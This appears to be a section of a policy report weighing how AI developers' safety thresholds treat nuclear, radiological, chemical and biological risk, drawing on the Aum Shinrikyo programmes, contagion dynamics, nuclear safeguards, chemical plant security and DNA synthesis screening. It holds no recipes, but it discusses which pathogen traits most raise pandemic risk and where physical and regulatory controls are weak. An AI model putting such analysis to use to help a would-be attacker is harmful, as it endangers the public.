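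But deterrence does little to stop someone who hopes to kill as many people as possible, or who expects to die anyway. It may also fail if an attacker wrongly believes that the disease will stay in one place, or that a vaccine will protect the people they want to spare.

The argument is therefore a good reason to expect few attempts, but a weaker reason to expect less harm from a successful one. If the prospect of a pandemic deters governments and most organised groups, a larger share of those still interested will probably be individuals and small extremist groups, who usually lack trained staff and laboratories. A model's advice might help these people most, although they would still face practical obstacles, so the argument does not justify ignoring help to novices.

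### Nuclear war as a rival worst case

War, like contagion, can lead to a catastrophe without a small upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb found that, apart from certain financial losses, only deaths in war behave as erratically as deaths in epidemics. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* describes how the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson discovered in the early 20th century that the frequency of wars falls as an inverse power of their severity, with small and immense wars on the same curve. Nuclear weapons could make the next immense war deadlier than any before it, so anyone who demands strict precaution in biology purely because of the worst case should demand it for nuclear weapons too.

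One nuclear explosion could destroy much of a city, but it doesn't set off further explosions by itself. The death toll keeps growing only if a government fires back and another responds, and each step requires a decision by people who already have nuclear weapons. A virus with an R above 1 spreads from patient to patient without any such decision, and stopping it takes effort.

This means a lone attacker could cause millions of deaths more directly with a contagious agent than with a nuclear device, leaving aside how hard it would be to get either. The difference shrinks if a terrorist explosion leads one nuclear state to blame another. It mostly disappears if a model helps a government build its first nuclear weapons, since that adds another country that could start or widen a nuclear war. The difference in scale therefore can't justify ignoring nuclear risk. An AI developer who takes less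 precaution against it needs another reason, such as evidence that a model could add little to a weapons programme.

### A threshold for "biological weapons" as a whole

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 cover known biological weapons without separating contagious agents from non-contagious ones. Under that wording, a model that seriously helped a novice with ricin would count the same as one that helped with a contagious virus. If the possibility of a pandemic is what justifies adding safeguards before anyone has proved the danger, that precaution should apply to contagious agents. Anthrax and toxins could then be treated like nerve agents, whether strictly or leniently.

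Developers can't rely on existing lists of dangerous agents to identify the ones that could cause a pandemic. The CDC's top-priority class, which OpenAI uses as a benchmark for its Critical threshold, includes anthrax, which doesn't normally spread from person to person. The CDC ranks agents on several kinds of danger, so a high rank doesn't mean that an agent could cause a pandemic.

R also changes with how people live and how many are immune. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith point out that smallpox spread only in stuttering chains when it was close to eradication, and that measles does the same when it returns to a place that had eliminated it. If immunity fades, a germ's R can rise from below 1 to above it. They also cite reports that human monkeypox became about 20 times as common after smallpox was eradicated, and they treat a rise in R as one possible explanation. A threshold based on contagion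 would therefore have to account for how well an agent could spread in today's population, and a developer would need to review that assessment from time to time.

It would also have to cover changes to an agent. Because the outcome depends so heavily on whether R is above or below 1, help that made a weakly contagious germ spread slightly better could matter more than help that made anthrax much deadlier. A test that gives a model a single score for biology could miss this. Two models might get the same score, one for its answers about toxins and the other for its answers about how viruses adapt to new hosts, and only the second would raise much concern about a pandemic.

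There is still a practical case for keeping all biological agents under one rule. Much of microbiology applies to both contagious and non-contagious organisms, so a classifier may not be able to determine from a single question about growing bacteria which kind the user has in mind. A company might reasonably use the same filter for both and accept extra false positives on anthrax and toxins. It could make the same choice for chemistry questions that overlap with biology.

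## Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological programmes compared

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, pursued both chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s with the same leader, money and aims. Its record is the closest thing to an experiment on whether terrorists would do better with one or the other. Its nerve agent killed about 20 people in two attacks, while its biological attacks apparently made nobody ill. In debates about AI, some conclude from this that biology is too hard for amateurs, while *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a similar group with AI help could do far more damage.

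### The sect and its weapons staff

Aum grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, founded in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara predicted an apocalypse that his followers were supposed first to prevent, then to survive, and finally to bring about. Bleek traces the last change to 1990, when Aum spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. By then members had already murdered a follower who wanted to leave, a lawyer who represented members' families, and the lawyer's wife and one-year-old son.

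Aum Shinrikyo's wealth is a poor measure of the resources behind its failed biological programme, because the sect spent much less on weapons than it had. CTC Sentinel (2026) puts the donations it could draw on at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* estimates its wealth at $1 billion. Bleek says only that Aum was willing to spend millions on its unconventional weapons programmes. Some of its effort went into fantasies. Members searched Nikola Tesla's papers in Serbia for earthquake machines, and the sect bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium.

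The two programmes also had different kinds of staff. Aum had chemists with advanced degrees and a purpose-built laboratory, and the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) calls its chemical capability remarkable for a group without state backing. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied veterinary medicine and virology but lacked the skill with bacteria that Aum's two serious biological projects, anthrax and botulinum toxin, required. Comparing the programmes therefore doesn't fully isolate the difference between chemical and biological weapons, because the chief biologist, unlike the chemists, was working outside his field.

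Much of what outsiders know about the biological work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, thinks nobody had questioned these people in detail about biology before, because Japanese investigators cared more about the weapons that had killed people. The interviews began in 2008, so the witnesses were recalling events from 15 or more years earlier. Later researchers have fewer people to ask, because Japan executed 13 people for Aum's crimes in July 2018, including Asahara (Adnkronos, *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*, 2026).

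### The biological attacks

CFR's *Aum Shinrikyo* cites a 1998 New York Times investigation that counted at least nine attempted biological attacks, all of which failed. In 1990 members sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. In 1993 they released what they hoped was anthrax in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995.

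Aum went ahead with its attacks despite plenty of evidence that its biological material was harmless. Bleek reports that the supposed toxin had no effect on mice, or on a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned. Several members accidentally breathed in the supposed anthrax and stayed well.

Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, writes that Aum's biological programme failed because the sect never had a strain of anthrax that could cause disease, the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, or anyone competent to do the work. Many writers had repeated the claim that Aum succeeded in making biological agents, which Leitenberg (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, called "serial propagation of misinformation". Danzig's team, however, could not establish whether Aum had produced anything deadly,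 according to Fox News' *Study*. Bleek thinks Aum most likely failed because it never had a dangerous organism, but adds that it would probably have failed at a later stage if it had.

Fear of the police set both programmes back. In autumn 1990 officers arrested three leaders for fraudulently buying land. The police did not know that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant there, but the sect took the arrests to mean a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not resume its biological work until 1992.

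### Matsumoto and Tokyo

On 27 June 1994 Aum members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto to kill judges hearing a case that involved the sect. The wind shifted, and the judges survived while people in a nearby apartment building died. The National Academies gives five deaths, the US State Department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2014* seven, and Fox News eight. One victim died in 2008, which accounts for part of the difference. About 500 people were hurt, and hospitals admitted 54.

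On 20 March 1995, during the morning rush hour, Aum members released sarin on three lines of the Tokyo subway. Most accounts give 13 deaths. The number of injured is less clear. The often-repeated figure of 6,000 may be the number of people who sought medical help, but the National Academies reports that 3,227 went to hospitals and 493 were admitted. It also quotes a contemporary account that attributed the pressure on hospitals mainly to "psychogenic" patients, whose symptoms came from fear.

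If a hospital admission counts as a serious injury, both attacks exceeded California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, though Matsumoto only narrowly. Neither would meet OpenAI's version on casualties alone, because it counts only deaths.

Leitenberg writes that Asahara wanted to start a war between the United States and Japan and topple the Japanese government. The subway attack fell far short of that, partly because Aum rushed it to disrupt the police investigation as officers closed in. Leitenberg describes the sarin as "hastily produced". Aum also never learned to spread any of its weapons with precision, according to Fox News, so at Matsumoto a change of wind saved the intended victims.

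The police could have prevented the Tokyo attack. They had chemical evidence of sarin within a week of Matsumoto, although for a time their main suspect was a local man whose wife was in a coma from the gas. Four months later, analysts found a trace of sarin in soil near an Aum building, and investigators learned that the sect had bought large amounts of the relevant chemicals. The police still did not confront the sect. The National Academies points to a law that shielded registered religious groups from investigation, Japan's lack of a law against making chemical weapons, and Aum's habit of fighting every challenge in court.

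The effect of policing on the death toll is hard to judge. Competent policing after Matsumoto would probably have saved the 13 people who died in Tokyo. But CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the Danzig study, says that even "remarkably lax" police work badly disrupted the sect and made it shelve its programmes several times. Without police to fear, Aum might have prepared for longer and killed many more people. The casualty figures therefore reflect Japanese policing as well as the difficulty of the chemistry.

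### Chemical weapons as the easier route

Danzig and his colleagues concluded that chemical weapons are probably much more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. Their rule of thumb, quoted by Fox News, was that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists need weeks, biologists need months and nuclear terrorists need years. At the report's launch, Danzig said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". The equipment and materials for the chemical work were also easy to buy.

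If this is right, a developer that looks only at worst cases will neglect chemical weapons, which Aum managed to use. Aum's results give this view limited support, since some of its ten chemical attacks killed people and none of its biological attacks did.

The rule of thumb doesn't fit Aum's history very well. The sect was already building a chemical plant in autumn 1990 but did not kill anyone with sarin until June 1994. The interruption explains some of the delay, but a group with money and qualified chemists still needed years rather than weeks. According to Leitenberg, no other non-state group made a chemical warfare agent of this kind for about 22 years, until the Islamic State produced poor-quality mustard gas in 2015. In the meantime, an Iraqi insurgent network recruited two chemists, but both were incompetent and failed to make the weapons it wanted.

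Trained people with time and money could therefore make chemical weapons, but that is far from showing that the novices in OpenAI's High threshold could. We can't infer from Aum's success how much a model would help someone with no training, because its chemists already knew most of what they could have learned from a model.

### Missing know-how, and whether AI could supply it

Most writers on the failure of Aum's biological programme attribute it to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a job and that written instructions can't fully convey. Bleek thinks tacit knowledge mattered more in Aum's biology than in its chemistry, because living organisms have to be kept alive and free of contamination. Miotto, writing for the European Leadership Network, gives the lack of it as the primary reason for the failure. Second Thoughts describes each step in biological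 work as dozens of small judgements, and notes that someone in an improvised laboratory may not find out for weeks why a culture has failed.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) draws the consequence for AI. Endo tried to turn a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax into a dangerous one and failed, although he had access to written instructions. The paper suggests that he might have succeeded with an AI assistant that tailored the instructions to him and helped him work out what had gone wrong. It distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge:

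- "Somatic" knowledge is in the body, like the muscle memory of using a pipette, and AI may hardly affect it.
- "Weak" knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has bothered to, as with small adjustments to a laboratory procedure. A model might supply a good deal of this.
- "Communal" knowledge is spread among people in different fields. A model trained on all of those fields might stand in for some of them.

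Leitenberg reports that a postdoctoral researcher at an established Japanese laboratory tried the same kind of procedure for six months without success and finally had to go to Paris for training, which gives an idea of how large the gap was. Whether AI would have changed the outcome for Endo depends on what that researcher learned in Paris. If the training was mainly a list of corrections, a chatbot could have given it to Endo, but it would have helped much less if the training took weeks of practice next to someone who knew the work.

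Researchers disagree about which is more typical. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and they say language models can put the elements of such success into words. But his work was chemistry, where Danzig would expect written instructions to help most, so it is weak evidence about work with bacteria. They also draw on past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses, which are more relevant to biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes a middle position, that general-purpose models can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge.

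*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that people who worry about AI overrate explicit information. In its account, a weapons programme also depends on tacit skill, on fitting the stages of the work together, and on an organisation that lasts. A model that answered all of Endo's questions correctly would have supplied only part of what the programme needed.

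Comparing Aum with the anthrax letters of 2001 can't show whether know-how or access to dangerous anthrax mattered more. Leitenberg attributes the letters to a highly trained researcher at the leading US biodefence laboratory, so one expert apparently did what a wealthy sect could not. But someone in that job would have had both the skill to handle dangerous anthrax and access to it, and Aum had neither.

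### Bad management

A third explanation is that the sect's own culture was its main problem. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that cults may be the organisations least suited to such work, because a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere makes sound scientific judgement difficult. CNAS reports that Aum's leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara. Endo told two senior colleagues that he had mastered in two weeks the procedure that the postdoctoral researcher had failed to master in six months. Neither colleague had any responsibility for the biological programme, and Leitenberg doubts that their training would have equipped them to help anyway.

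Secrecy made the problem worse. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes themselves, and some leaders even drove the trucks. Nobody could ask an outside expert to check the work. According to Bleek, the sect also avoided legitimate suppliers of organisms because it feared that investigators would trace an order.

The healthy mice and the unharmed man in the tank are the best evidence for this explanation. Aum's members had already found out that their toxin was useless and carried on, so they didn't need a better source of information to tell them. A chatbot might have given Asahara an independent opinion of Endo's claims, but he would have had to ask for it and believe it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) makes the general point that knowledge of how to build a weapon has rarely been the only obstacle, and that lower knowledge barriers lead to successful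 attacks only if material and organisational barriers also fall.

Bad management can't explain why Aum's chemical programme got further than its biological one, however. The chemists worked for the same leader, under the same secrecy and fear of the police, and they still made sarin. Dysfunction is a good explanation of why Aum never came near its apocalypse with either kind of weapon, but the difference between the programmes must also reflect either the nature of the work or Aum's having the right specialists only for chemistry.

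### How much one case can carry

Bleek calls Aum "stranger than fiction" and warns against generalising from it. Aum's biological programme failed for so many reasons that fixing one would probably not have been enough, so it is hard to say how much AI help would have changed. A model might have corrected Endo's technique but left him with a poor way of spreading the result, or it might have helped at every stage. Judging this would require comparing Aum with a version of itself that had a competent bacteriologist, which the case does not provide.

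Experts have drawn different conclusions from the same facts. Soon after the attack, *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* described it as weakening a long-standing taboo and raising the prospect of similar attacks. In 2018, Leitenberg rated the threat from all four CBRN classes as very low and called earlier official exercises exaggerated or even hysterical, partly because government modellers assumed a high-quality weapon without asking who could make one. Danzig was struck by the sect's persistence and compared the danger to Russian roulette, in which a group can fail many times before it reaches a loaded chamber. Asahara himself reportedly decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

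The case has also had more influence than a single case deserves. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, describes how Aum became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services around the world, and suggests that this may have drawn attention away from more conventional threats. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they designed their tests around Aum's difficulties, since a future group might have a good bacteriologist and no chemist.

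Aum's choice of biological agents is the biggest limit on what its record can show about whether chemical and biological risks warrant the same precaution. The group concentrated on two that aren't contagious, so even complete success could not have started an epidemic. Its record is a reason to take chemical weapons at least as seriously as non-contagious biological ones when the attacker is a small group. But it provides almost no evidence about how such a group would fare with a contagious virus, for which Endo's training in virology would at least have been relevant.

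## Materials, controls and medical defences in each domain

Aum Shinrikyo could buy the chemicals it needed for sarin, but it apparently never got a dangerous strain of anthrax and never came close to obtaining uranium. Expert advice alone would not have given it the strain or the uranium. Some people conclude that an AI model needs strong safeguards only where other barriers are weak. OpenAI makes this argument about nuclear weapons, citing the difficulty of getting fissile material. Applied consistently, the argument supports some of what developers now do but counts against how they treat radiological and chemical risk.

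### Why advice is worth less behind a material barrier

Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker gets the material and knows how to use it. If the two are independent, the chance of success is the product of their probabilities. In the invented figures below, a model raises the chance that the attacker has the knowledge from 10% to 50%.

| Chance of getting the material | Chance of success without the model | Chance of success with the model | Increase in percentage points |
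|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.004 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 |
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 25% | 20 |

The model makes success five times as likely in every row, but the absolute increase in the last row is 5,000 times that in the first. A company that reported only the fivefold rise would hide most of the difference between the domains.

The table leaves out the harm each attack would do. If the attack in the first row would kill 500,000 people and the one in the last row would kill 100, the model adds 20 expected deaths per attempt in both cases. A strong material barrier therefore justifies weaker safeguards only if it reduces the chance of success by a larger factor than the weapon increases the harm.

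The barrier also has to last as long as people can use the model. If the material became easy to get, advice that had been nearly worthless would become dangerous. A company that runs the model on its own servers could then tighten the safeguards, but a company that had published the weights couldn't take them back.

An average across attackers can also mislead, because some already have the material. An employee may work with it every day, and some governments make their own. For these attackers, the probability of obtaining the material is close to 1, and the outcome depends on what they know.

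### Fissile material

Producing highly enriched uranium or plutonium takes large, specialised plants, so governments concentrate their controls on the material and the equipment for making it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except five nuclear powers gives up nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it isn't diverting material from civilian use. The IAEA calls these checks "safeguards", a term unrelated to the safeguards on AI models. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The main supplier countries also coordinate their export rules to stop a buyer refused by one country from going to another.

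IAEA inspectors check whether governments are diverting the material, but each country is responsible for protecting it from theft. The best public evidence of how well countries do this comes from an IAEA database of lost, stolen and trafficked material. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), countries reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025. Of these, 359 (nearly 8%) probably involved trafficking or malicious use, and the intent was unclear in another 24%. The rest were mostly cases such as improper disposal.

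About 14% of the incidents, or roughly 650, involved nuclear material, a category that includes ordinary uranium and thorium as well as fissile material. Most seizures of weapons-usable material involved grams. A few involved kilograms, the last in 1994.

These figures support OpenAI's view that a small group would struggle to get enough fissile material, but they cover only what the authorities noticed and reported. Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating countries reported anything in 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA doesn't know how many sales succeeded. The total for 2025 was 236 incidents, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports, so a single year's count is a poor guide to whether the problem is growing. Over the longer term, incidents involving nuclear material have declined.

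The largest current gap in the controls is in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into them. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stockpile, 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, dates from the day the strikes began. The agency can't determine the stockpile's current size or location. In June 2026 it said it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

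The dispute was still unresolved in November. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared in 2025 but has not let the IAEA inspect. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany used an IAEA board meeting to accuse Iran of "stonewalling".

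Inspectors can no longer account for hundreds of kilograms of Iran's uranium, while the reassuring figures for seizures are in grams. The inspectors' loss of access doesn't mean the uranium is missing, and Iran has strong reason to guard it. The strikes also made it harder for Iran to produce more by destroying or badly damaging its other enrichment plants. Still, a developer that relies on the barriers to obtaining nuclear material depends partly on inspections, which a war can end within days.

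If that barrier failed, doctors could do little, because an explosion in a city would destroy hospitals and kill their staff, so almost all the protection has to come beforehand.

### Radioactive sources in hospitals and industry

Radioactive sources that could be used in a dirty bomb are much more widespread than fissile material. Hospitals use them to treat cancer, and industrial firms use them to inspect welds and analyse materials. About 60% of the incidents in the IAEA's database involved radioactive material other than nuclear material, roughly four times the share that involved nuclear material. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993. It adds that thieves may simply think the equipment has a high resale or scrap value, as the men at Goiânia did. Physics Today reports that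 the IAEA has confirmed a link to trafficking in nearly 4% of the thefts.

These sources are less well protected than fissile material mainly because of how people use them. A country can keep its plutonium at a few guarded sites and tightly restrict access, but a hospital has to keep its source near patients and staff, and a construction firm has to take one from job to job. The IAEA estimates that carriers make 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material a year for peaceful purposes. Owners may also abandon sources that are still dangerous, as happened at Goiânia.

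Most radioactive sources that go missing couldn't do much harm. The IAEA ranks sources in five categories by how dangerous they are. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, reports that 18 of the 20 thefts in the 2024 data involved the two least dangerous categories, and ten of those sources were still missing. The other two thefts involved more dangerous sources, and the authorities recovered both. The IAEA (2025) judged that only three of that year's 147 incidents were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. One year is a small sample, but it suggests that countries keep better track of the more dangerous sources.

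The radiological barrier is still much weaker than the nuclear one. A developer who wants to treat the two domains alike would have to argue instead that a model adds little because lack of knowledge isn't an attacker's main obstacle. That may be right, but it is a claim about uplift that the developer has to test, and Gupta and colleagues' radiological result is some evidence against it.

Governments can also remove the material by helping hospitals replace some radioactive machines with X-ray equipment. Once the material is gone, advice cannot help anyone steal it. The removal carries its own risks, however, and the Harborview leak in Seattle happened while contractors were removing such a machine.

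After an attack, officials can use radiation detectors to decide which areas to close, and drugs can help the body get rid of some radioactive substances. Doctors used one such drug after the Goiânia accident. These measures don't prevent the economic damage.

### Chemicals and the plants that store them

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and an inspectorate, the OPCW. The treaty sorts the chemicals it monitors into three schedules. The first lists warfare agents and closely related chemicals with almost no peaceful use, which members may make only in small amounts for purposes such as medical research. The second covers chemicals with some commercial uses, and the third those that industry makes in large quantities. Members must declare plants that handle more than set amounts, and OPCW inspectors visit a selection of them.

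The OPCW verified the destruction of the last declared chemical weapons stockpile in July 2023. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Syria's incomplete declarations show that members can cheat. The treaty's schedules of controlled chemicals also leave out many toxic chemicals that factories and waterworks use every day. Outside the treaty, exporting countries coordinate their licences for precursors, the chemicals used to make weapons, and the European Union restricts sales to the public of certain chemicals that can be made into explosives.

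International controls are therefore fairly extensive, but the United States has dropped an important domestic one, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). CFATS began in 2007 and required high-risk plants to meet 18 security standards on matters such as access, staff vetting and cybersecurity. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities counted as high-risk. Government inspectors were supposed to visit the high-risk ones every two years and could order them to correct problems.

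The program lapsed in July 2023 because Congress didn't renew its legal authority. Renewal had support from both parties, and the House of Representatives had voted 409–1 for it. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage just before the Senate's summer break. More than three years later, plant owners still decide for themselves how much security they need.

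Officials and companies told GAO that staff vetting was the part of the program they missed most. When the program ended, it was checking about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't consult themselves. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, but CISA, the agency responsible for chemical security, did not agree.

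CISA still offers free advice and training through its voluntary ChemLock program. But its staff working directly on chemical security fell from 214 in the 2024 fiscal year to 52 in 2025, and the agency cut back services such as on-site assessments.

None of this shows that attacks have become more common. CISA told GAO that it had not assessed the effect of the lapse, and many companies presumably kept the fences and alarms they had already installed. The possible harm is large, however, because more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a plant with high-risk chemicals. Homeland Security officials have said the worst case could be as bad as a nuclear explosion. No chemical release on record has been that destructive, though the leak at Bhopal killed thousands.

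The argument from other barriers therefore supports more precaution in chemistry than developers now take. A check on people with direct access to dangerous chemicals ended in July 2023, a few months before the first frontier safety frameworks came out. A company that cites physical barriers as a reason to worry less about nuclear weapons should, to be consistent, worry more about chemical attacks, including sabotage, because of this loss.

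Medicine offers some protection after chemical exposure. Antidotes exist for nerve agents, and washing removes many chemicals from the skin, but both work best within minutes. Most patients' outcomes therefore depend on whether rescuers recognise the poison quickly and have the right supplies nearby, which a city can prepare for.

### Biological materials and DNA screening

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectorate. Its members spent years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Inspection would be harder than in the nuclear domain because dangerous organisms can be grown from a small sample and vaccine makers use much of the same equipment as a weapons programme. Many countries license the laboratories that hold dangerous organisms, and exporting countries coordinate their rules on organisms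 and equipment, but nobody keeps worldwide accounts of pathogens as the IAEA does for plutonium.

Governments have recently paid more attention to synthetic DNA, which companies make to order for laboratories. To screen an order, the supplier compares it with known dangerous sequences and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening to concern after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and DNA companies used it voluntarily.

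ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes US rules from April 2024 that required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that followed the framework. An executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace those rules, and the replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that replaces a system based largely on suppliers' own assurances. The standards agency NIST will write the screening standards and test whether screeners meet them. Suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, will have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised.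 A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it binds only recipients of federal research funding. It also depends on NIST getting enough funding, and a later administration could revise it. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), one of them was introduced in the House on 31 August and was still in committee. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a Senate bill by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by all companies selling to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests.

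The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also support such a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes the open letter they signed in June 2026. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers, whose industry would bear the cost, signed it as well. They have a commercial reason to support the law, because firms that screen now have to compete with firms that don't.

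*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 goals for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. The goals are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, for 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, and for DNA to stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers. Even if the field reaches these goals, its system will be less complete than the one for fissile material.

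Anthropic singles out biology partly because, in its view, material barriers have fallen. Screening is meant to restore one of them. A developer that accepts Anthropic's reasoning should be willing to relax its biological safeguards somewhat if screening becomes universal and works well, but neither has happened yet.

### Vaccines, surveillance and treatment

Controls on materials are weaker in biology than in the nuclear domain, but governments can do more after a biological attack begins, because a contagious disease takes time to spread. If cases double every week, detecting an outbreak three weeks earlier means facing an eighth as many cases.

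Vaccines lower the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each case infects. If that number is R without vaccination, and a fully effective vaccine protects a share v of the population, it falls to R × (1 − v). The outbreak shrinks when this is below 1, so v must exceed 1 − 1/R. An R of 2 requires protecting more than half the population, and an R of 5 requires more than 80%. No antidote for a chemical has a comparable effect, because treating one victim of a gas attack doesn't protect anyone else.

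But a vaccine has to exist first. Countries hold stocks against some known threats, including smallpox and anthrax, and doctors can treat anthrax with antibiotics if they start early. Against a new virus, there may be no vaccine or treatment. The first widely tested COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months to arrive, which was very fast by past standards, but well over a million people had already died. Medical defences are therefore more reassuring against known agents than against new ones, which fits the higher thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic set for novel threats.

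*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the American policy for screening synthetic DNA, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who calls screening only one measure among many. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also combines prevention with detection, attribution, response and recovery. Its title reflects the idea that an attacker has less reason to try if the target can cope.

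AI may strengthen these defences. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes plans to give trusted institutions the company's life-science models for work on vaccines, treatments, diagnostics and early warning, as well as masks and cleaner indoor air. OpenAI wants defences to improve faster than the risk grows, but concedes that progress also depends on laboratories, manufacturing and public trust, which a model can't supply. Material barriers therefore slow defenders too, since a health service needs factories and millions of willing patients even if an attacker needs just one laboratory.

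The table sums up the barriers in late 2026.

| Domain | What is under control | Who controls it | How completely | Rising or falling | Medical defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Fissile material and the equipment to make it | Governments, the IAEA and export-control authorities | Tightly in most countries; a few stand outside the treaty | Long decline in reported incidents, but inspectors have lost access in Iran | Very little |
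| Radiological | Sources in medicine and industry | National regulators and the owners | Unevenly; better for the most dangerous sources | Mixed; more reports, partly because detection has improved | Some drugs; mainly evacuation and clean-up |
| Chemical | Scheduled chemicals, precursors and high-risk plants | The OPCW, governments and plant owners | Well for warfare agents, less so for common industrial chemicals | Treaty controls steady; US plant security rules gone since 2023 | Antidotes and washing, if quick |
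| Biological | Dangerous organisms, laboratories and synthetic DNA | Governments and DNA suppliers; no international inspectorate | Partly; screening is still voluntary for many buyers and suppliers | US screening rules rising, while the technology gets cheaper | Potentially strong, but slow for new diseases |

### Objections to relying on other barriers

The simple multiplication assumes that access to the material is unrelated to having the knowledge, but in practice the two often go together. Suppose that of 1,000 would-be attackers, ten could get the material and 100 have the knowledge. If the two are unrelated, one person on average has both, and a model that raises the number with the knowledge to 500 raises that average to five. But the model adds nobody if all ten people with access are already experts, and could add as many as ten if none of them is. A developer therefore needs to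 know who has access to the material, as well as how many people do.

Barriers can also fail at the same time. A civil war may leave guard posts, customs offices and hospitals unstaffed in the same month. If three barriers each fail a tenth of the time, all three would fail at once only one time in a thousand if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if the same crises caused every failure. Institutions can create a similar link when each relies on the others. An AI company may relax its precautions because plants have guards, while a government cuts inspections because it has seen no attacks, and neither learns that the other has cut back.

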